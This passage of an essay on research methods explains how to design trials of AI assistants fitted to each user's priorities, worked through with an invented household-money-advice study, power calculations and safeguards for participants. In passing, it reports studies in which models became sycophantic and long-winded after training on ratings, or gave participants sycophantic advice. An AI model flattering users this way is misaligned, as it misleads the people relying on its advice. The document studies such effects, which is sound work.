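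To repeat a study of live conversations, researchers need access to the same model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can keep a copy. Llama 3, one of the three models in the medical study, is open-weight. Researchers depend on companies to keep old versions of other models available. The experts suggested that companies could guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, or let researchers use stored versions under supervision.

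Vaccaro says researchers should record the exact version of the model, the date they used it, its settings, and the full wording of every instruction. A name like "GPT-4" is not enough, because a company can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Even with an open-weight model, researchers should record whether they compressed it to save memory.

Even if researchers preserve the AI so they can repeat a study, the participants will have changed. Another expert noted that participants tested six months later will be more used to language models. Someone who has spent a year with better models might find a stored one from 2024 clumsy, however well it matched their values.

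Researchers need to repeat a study with the original model to find out whether the published result was a fluke. A hospital about to buy a robot mainly needs to know whether the result holds for current systems, which requires repeating the study with a current model and new participants. As one expert told Paskov and colleagues, a human study is "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun".

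### Rerunning studies with simulated people

Language models could make studies easier to rerun by simulating the participants. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that reads a published study and turns it into a program that shows information to simulated participants, asks them questions and analyses the answers. A researcher can then change a question or a condition and run the study again within minutes.

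Twelve social scientists each used the tool to rebuild a study they knew well, and all of them finished. Together they reviewed 98 points, about eight per study, that the tool had flagged as missing, unclear or contradictory. This may be the most useful result for replication, because a laboratory repeating one of these studies with real people would have run into the same gaps. Liu and colleagues say that simulated answers cannot replace human evidence for claims about people.

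The simulated patients in the medical study were a poor guide to real ones, and simulated users poorly predicted which personalised model a given person would like. Simulated results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the experiment. Vaccaro used language models as participants in 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number one has just seen. The models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on the model, the wording and other reasonable choices. The cost of running an experiment with people limits how many versions a researcher can try before reporting one, and using simulated participants almost removes that limit.

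Using a language model to simulate participants in alignment studies also risks circularity, because the model may well have learned from the many published papers reporting that people trust those who share their values. If it simulated 89 participants in the hostage study and its answers showed more trust in the similar agents, those answers might only reflect the published findings.

Paskov and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, using simulated participants to find faults in a design and real ones to test the hypothesis. A simulated pilot of the hostage study might have revealed that the agents' advice didn't convey the intended values, but it could not have shown whether people would trust the agents.

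### The case for simple testbeds

A simple testbed lets researchers control what they can't control in real life. In the card game, they varied how well people's information fitted the AI's by dealing different cards. In a hospital, the cases where a doctor's judgment fits an AI's badly may also be the hardest, so researchers couldn't tell whether the poor fit or the difficulty caused the errors. Researchers could also test the learning-only robot in the search game, even though no company would sell one.

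The experts told Paskov and colleagues that longer studies in ordinary settings carry a higher risk that participants will share tips or that people in the control group will use an AI anyway. Such studies are more realistic, but it can be hard to tell what caused their results.

One of the same experts took the opposing view, asking, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" This is a fair objection to using a laboratory number as a forecast. A hospital could infer almost nothing about how much its patients would trust a robot from the search game's gain of 0.23 on a trust slider. The objection is weaker when researchers use the laboratory to find out why alignment helps, because a cause can operate in many settings even if the size of its effect differs.

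Bhat and Shi's two experiments suggest one such cause, which is that learning a user's priorities helps when the robot's starting assumptions suit that user badly. The hospital could test this on its wards. A robot that learns each patient's priorities should do better than one set to the average where some patients mainly want to avoid pain and others mainly want to walk again soon, but no better where nearly all patients want the same thing. If both predictions held, the explanation would hold on the wards as well as in the game, even if the gain in trust were a fraction of what the students reported.

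## How to design a better study

*PRISM-X* compared a model fitted to each person with one fitted to everybody, and other trials followed people for weeks, but none did both. A study that did both could show whether personal alignment leaves people better off than a good general-purpose assistant would.

The example for this procedure is an invented study in which an AI assistant gives people advice about household money for four weeks. Money is a good topic because people have different financial goals, but many financial questions, such as which of two loans costs less, have a right answer.

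### Choose a claim and a target

A study can test one step between alignment and benefit, such as whether people trust an assistant more when they notice that it is aligned with them. The money study tests all the steps together, by checking whether an assistant that follows a person's own priorities leads to better money decisions than one that follows the average person's. It also measures each step separately, so that if the decisions are no better, researchers can see which step failed.

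The researchers also have to decide whether the assistant should match a person's current preferences or their considered judgement. A man may say on payday that he would rather take a holiday than pay off his credit card, but his considered judgement may be different once he sees that the delay would cost him £300 in interest. Current preferences are a reasonable target for a music app. For money advice, considered judgement seems better, because people live with the results for months.

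In the example, participants choose between 40 pairs of options, such as clearing £500 of debt or spending £500 on a trip. The researchers show them what their choices would add up to over a year, let them revise, and repeat the exercise a week later. The researchers then use the final choices to work out how much weight each person gives to five priorities: clearing debt, building savings, enjoying the present, saving time and helping family.

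A study should use half of the pairs to set up the assistant and the other half to judge the results. Any questionnaire will include some careless answers, and if the same answers served both purposes, the assistant would get credit for following a person's mistakes.

### Compare three assistants

The researchers assign each participant at random to one of three groups, or arms:

- The own-fit assistant uses the participant's own weights.
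- The average-fit assistant uses the average weights of participants in the same country.
- The other-fit assistant uses the weights of another participant from the same country, picked at random.

All three run on the same model and have the same facts about the participant's income, debts and household. Only the five weights differ.

A study should give the assistants it compares the same facts about each user, because knowing someone's situation can help even if an assistant doesn't share their priorities. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of those whose chatbot had their personal details said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those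 whose chatbot did not. Their wellbeing was also slightly better than in the unpersonalised group, but no better than in the hobby group. The two versions gave about the same amount of advice. These differences between the two versions could have come from knowing people's circumstances, matching what they cared about, or sounding personal.

The third arm helps separate the last two explanations. An assistant with someone else's weights still has definite priorities and mentions them in its advice, so it can sound as personal as one with the participant's own weights. The average-fit assistant may sound blander because averaging pulls the weights towards the middle. If own fit beats average fit but not other fit, the gain probably came from sounding personal or taking a clear position.

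Automated tests suggest that a profile can have an effect even when it is wrong. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an AI evaluator compared answers written with and without a user's profile. It chose the answer written without the profile 62.5% of the time when it could not see the profile, and 54.8% when it could. A scrambled profile shifted its choices 43% as far as the real one did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly tests models for sycophancy by giving them no user identity, the right one or a wrong one.

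The other-fit arm cannot replace the average-fit arm, however, because the lead over other fit is the sum of two gaps:

own − other = (own − average) + (average − other)

If an assistant aligned to its user does much better than one aligned to a stranger, the reason may be only that the stranger's priorities do harm. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in a language model that categorised news articles with the help of each user's earlier articles. The model was 10.1 percentage points more accurate with the user's own history than with a random user's, but only 2.3 points more accurate than a model trained to work without any history. Lists of the earlier articles' categories, without any text, reproduced 86% of the 10.1-point gap, which suggests that swapping in another user's history did harm mainly by changing the topic. The money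 study avoids changing the topic by swapping only the weights, so no assistant will bring up details of a stranger's finances, such as a mortgage.

If, as before, the harm from a mismatch is the square of the distance between the assistant's weight and the person's, the other-fit assistant does twice as much harm on average as the average-fit one, because the participant and the stranger both vary around the average. Own fit should then lead other fit by twice as much as it leads average fit. If it leads average fit by more than it leads other fit, something besides the match is affecting the results.

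### Keep competence and agreement equal, or measure them

One assistant could do better than another for reasons unrelated to priorities. In *PRISM-X*, training on people's ratings also made the models more sycophantic and long-winded. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the personalised chatbots had extra instructions that may have made people less receptive to their advice. The money study therefore gives all three assistants the same instructions and length limit.

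Before the trial, the researchers ask each version several hundred money questions with known answers and compare the versions' accuracy. Kirk and colleagues ran a similar check with 297 people before their month-long trial and confirmed that making their chatbot warmer did not make it noticeably less coherent.

Agreement is harder to equalise. An assistant aligned with a participant's priorities will usually recommend what they already favour, and forcing it to object more often would make it less aligned. But all three assistants should be equally likely to correct factual mistakes. If a participant believes that the loan with the lower monthly payment always costs less overall, each assistant should correct them. Researchers can plant such mistakes in test conversations and count how often each assistant corrects them.

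For real choices, participants record which way they are leaning before they see the advice, so that prior agreement does not count as reliance.

A better study would deal with agreement by including some questions on which all three assistants give identical advice. This is better than comparing only participants whose assistants agreed with them equally often, because the choice of assistant affects how much agreement people get. Someone who got little agreement from an own-fit assistant probably has unusual habits, while someone who got little from an other-fit assistant may be ordinary. Comparing the two would bring back the differences between groups that random assignment removed.

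### Check whether people noticed the match

Each week, participants rate how much they agree with two statements: "The assistant puts the same things first as I do" and "The advice seems meant for me personally". If the design works, own fit will score highest on the first statement, and own fit and other fit will score about equally on the second. If other fit scores much lower on the second, it has not controlled for the feeling of personalisation.

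*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports a two-way check like this with 240 people. Giving an assistant context about the user raised ratings on the context questions by 2.18 points on a seven-point scale and did not change ratings on the style questions. Adapting the assistant's style raised the style ratings by only 0.51 points, so a null result for style would have been harder to interpret.

People who don't know which arm each transcript came from should also read a sample and try to identify each assistant's priorities. If they can't, the weights barely changed the advice. The researchers should keep participants who failed to notice the match, because removing them from one arm would make the groups no longer comparable.

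### Measure more than trust

| What to measure | How the money study measures it |
|---|---|
| Trust | A questionnaire every week |
| Reliance | Six set questions a week, with advice that is right on four and wrong on two |
| Result | Independent money advisers score the participant's three biggest money decisions of the month |
| Own verdict | The participant rates the same decisions six weeks after the last session |

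The set questions are about invented households. Participants answer, see the advice, answer again, and earn a small payment if their final answer is right. Because the advice is identical in all three arms, any difference in how people respond to it must come from their earlier experience with their assistant. The researchers report separately how often people switch to the advised answer when it is right and how often they resist it when it is wrong.

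The advisers see the options a participant had and the priorities from the held-back half of the questionnaire, but aren't told which study arm the participant was in. They score each decision from 0 to 100, and also score three decisions from the month before the study as a baseline. The researchers add up the fees and interest each person paid, an outcome measure that requires no judgement.

Every participant gives a verdict at the end, including those who ignored the advice. Comparing only those who followed it would be misleading, because they may differ from other people in ways unrelated to the assistant. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who followed the advice reported better wellbeing than people who didn't, but this was just as true in the group that had only talked about hobbies.

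To limit false positives, the researchers name the advisers' score as the main outcome, and own fit against average fit as the main comparison.

### Decide how small a difference would matter

Researchers should base the smallest effect of interest on something people care about. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with back pain, who mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. They say they feel "slightly better" instead of the same once their mark has changed by 9 millimetres.

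The money researchers could find a similar point in a pilot by asking people whether their decisions had gone better than in the month before. Suppose most people said "slightly better" only when their score had risen by at least 4 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, a 4-point rise is a *d* of 0.2. A company might instead ask what gain would justify the cost of collecting every user's priorities.

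The study should be able to detect a difference of 0.2 if there is one, and to rule it out if there is none. Ruling it out requires an equivalence test, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists. Researchers run two one-sided tests, one to reject a true difference of −0.2 or lower and the other to reject a true difference of 0.2 or higher. If both succeed, they can conclude that any difference is smaller than 0.2 in either direction. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

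For 90% power, the two tasks need similar numbers:

people per arm to detect a difference of 0.2 = 2 × (1.960 + 1.282)² / 0.2² ≈ 526

people per arm to rule it out = 2 × (1.645 + 1.645)² / 0.2² ≈ 542

In the first formula, 1.282 replaces the 0.84 used earlier for 80% power. In the second formula, the first 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold of each one-sided test. The other 1.645 comes from splitting the 10% risk of failure between the two tests, since the study has to pass both. The second formula assumes that the true difference is zero. If it were 0.1, ruling out a difference of 0.2 would take far more people.

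The money study needs 1,626 people to finish, 542 in each of three arms. Kirk and colleagues lost 11% of their participants over four weeks, and Luettgau and colleagues lost about 5% before their follow-up. With both losses, the money study would lose about 15% of its participants, so it needs to recruit 1,626 / 0.85, or about 1,913 people.

Adjusting for the baseline scores can reduce this number. If they correlate at 0.6 with the final scores, they account for 0.6², or 36%, of the variation between people, so the study needs 36% fewer participants. That brings the requirement down to 347 per arm, or 1,225 recruits.

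Keeping the full sample seems wiser, because nobody knows the correlation in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. Detecting a difference of 0.2 at that threshold requires 836 people per arm without the adjustment and 535 with it, so 1,913 recruits would be enough.

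The next table shows how the researchers would interpret different results at the ordinary threshold, with the baseline adjustment.

| Lead of own fit over average fit (*d*) | People per arm | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 542 | −0.05 to 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.13 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 0.11 | 542 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.21 | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter |
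| 0.25 | 542 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.35 | There is a benefit, probably large enough to matter |
| 0.11 | 100 | −0.08 to 0.30 | −0.11 to 0.33 | Undetermined |

A lead of 0.11 settles the question in the large study and leaves it open in the small one.

### Recruit people whose priorities differ

Fitting an AI to each user can help only if users' priorities differ, so researchers should check the spread of priorities as they recruit. To get enough variety, they might need to look for retired people, self-employed people, or people who support relatives abroad. If people with unusual priorities make up a larger share of the sample than of the population, the researchers should weight the results to correct for this, or they will overstate the average benefit.

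If half the participants live in Britain and half in India, the study can estimate the average benefit across both countries, but it is too small to show whether the benefit differs between them. Each country's benefit is a difference between two group averages, so comparing the countries involves the random error of four averages instead of two.

If own fit beat average fit by 0.3 in one country and 0.1 in the other, detecting that difference of 0.2 with 90% power would take about 1,050 people per arm in each country, or 6,300 across three arms and two countries. That is before dropout and without the baseline adjustment. If the margins were 0.25 and 0.15, the study would need more than 25,000 people.

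The researchers should still publish the estimate and interval for each country so that others can later combine them with their own. They could also examine whether people whose priorities are further from the average gain more from personal fit. The case for personal alignment implies that they do, both within and between countries.

### Register the plan and what each result would mean

Preregistration means publishing the study plan before collecting data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that the plan specify the wording of prompts, the model's version and settings, the analysis, the limits of the claims, and which tests will share a correction for multiple testing. It also suggests registering in stages, since researchers usually have to revise their prompts after trying them. After a two-day pilot with 119 people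 showed that their chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional tone of a conversation, Akbulut and colleagues changed its instructions before the main trial.

The money researchers should also register in advance what they would conclude from each pattern of results, because almost any pattern can be interpreted as a success afterwards. In this table, "the same" means the difference passed an equivalence test.

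| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Own fit leads both other arms on trust and on decisions | Personal alignment helps, and seeming personal does not explain all of the gain |
| Own fit leads on trust, but decisions are the same | People like the match but make no better decisions because of it |
| Own fit leads on trust, and people accept more right advice and more wrong advice | Alignment makes people more compliant, so the benefit depends on how often the assistant is right |
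| Trust is the same, but own fit leads on decisions | Alignment helps without raising trust, and a study of trust alone would have missed it |
| Own fit and average fit are the same, and both beat other fit | A bad mismatch does harm, but the average is good enough |
| Own fit and other fit are the same, and both beat average fit | The gain comes from sounding personal or taking a clear line |
| All three are the same, and people noticed the match | Priorities matter too little in this task to justify fitting an assistant to each person |
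| All three are the same, and readers cannot tell the assistants' priorities apart | The fitting failed, so the study did not test alignment |
| Advisers score own-fit decisions higher, but participants later rate them lower | The questionnaire may have measured the wrong priorities, or the advisers misjudged what people wanted |
| The intervals are too wide for either test | The question remains open |

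### Follow up and share the materials

By a follow-up six weeks after the last session, participants will have seen a card statement or two and will know whether they still like what they bought. A longer wait would reveal more, but more participants would drop out. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 chatbot users (37.1%) answered a second survey about a year after the first. If disappointed participants are the least likely to reply, the answers will make an assistant look better than it was.

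Participants should be free to stop using the assistant and still get paid for answering the surveys. The share who stop is a useful result. The researchers should then analyse each participant in the arm they started in, however little they used the assistant. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) did this in a six-week trial of a wellbeing app. Participants should also report any money advice they got from other chatbots, since outside help would make the three arms look more alike.

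*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 items to report, each of which received more than two thirds of the votes on an expert panel. They include the model version, the prompts, the code, whether the model had memory between sessions, and any ties to AI companies. The researchers in the money study could publish all of that, along with the set questions and the advisers' scoring guide. Most of the conversations should stay under restricted access because they would contain private financial details, and the checklist treats transcripts as optional.

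Researchers should state the limits of their conclusion, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. Here, the conclusion would apply only to adults in two countries who took household money advice from one model for four weeks.

### Protect the people with a mismatched assistant

Giving someone an assistant with a stranger's priorities seems defensible because researchers don't know that it does serious harm, and people already take advice from chatbots that were never fitted to them. Some earlier studies have treated participants more harshly. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, gave them three weeks of sycophantic advice. But money advice can do lasting damage, as when an assistant that puts enjoyment first encourages someone deep in debt to book a holiday.

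All three assistants should therefore follow the same safety rules, such as never recommending a missed payment or a high-cost loan. Luettgau and colleagues trained a model on professionals' ratings of advice and used it to screen every message before participants saw it. A later review found that 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one of these messages. Sharing these rules makes the assistants more alike, so the study may understate the harm a mismatched assistant could do without the rules.

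Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. Luettgau and colleagues also counted participants whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened, and found similar rates of about 6% to 8% in every condition. In the money study, an independent monitor would count missed payments and new expensive debts in each arm, and could stop an arm early.

Informed consent is difficult here because participants who are told everything about the third arm will watch for signs of a stranger's priorities, which could exaggerate how much they notice. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone beforehand that some assistants may suit them less well, and to explain the details afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues told participants at the end which version they had used and let them have their data deleted. Researchers running the money study could also offer everyone a month with an assistant fitted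 to their own priorities. Participants whose weights go to a stranger should agree to this in advance, and researchers should share only the five numbers from their records.

### Cheaper versions

Paying 1,913 recruits £12 an hour, the rate in *PRISM-X*, for about six hours each would cost about £138,000, which is more than many teams can afford.

A small team could begin with only the own-fit and other-fit arms. If harm is proportional to the square of the mismatch, a lead of 0.2 over average fit implies a lead of 0.4 over other fit, which takes only 132 people per arm to detect. A lead would justify adding the third arm, though it would not show that personal fit beats the average. If the true lead turned out to be close to zero, the larger study would probably not be worth running.

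Ten universities could instead recruit 192 people each. Every site should run all three arms, so that differences between sites affect each arm equally, and the analysis should adjust for site, as *AI for Proactive Mental Health* did. The sites would also need to use the same model version and instructions, so that they all run the same study.

A sequential design lets researchers stop early if the answer is already clear. They have to plan each look at the data in advance and use a stricter significance threshold, because testing twice at 5% raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%. A common correction for two looks is to test at about 2.9% each time. Studies that stop early because of a large effect tend to overestimate it, so a team that mainly wants to know the size of the benefit should collect the full planned sample.

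Product trials could supply many more participants. A company testing a personalisation feature may already assign users to versions at random. It could add an average-fit arm and survey users some weeks later. The researchers should secure the right to publish before they see any results.

Teams without a company's help might use a browser extension to add a set of priorities to each question that participants send to their usual chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) used a similar extension to block AI assistants for randomly chosen ChatGPT users and to check that they complied. A team using this method would not control which model participants used or when it changed.

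A study with 100 people per arm can be useful if the team states which effects it can rule out. Lakens calculates that such a study has 80% power to rule out differences larger than about 0.41 standard deviations if the true difference is zero. A result like this could refute a claim that fitting an AI to its users greatly improves their decisions, but it would not rule out a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations.
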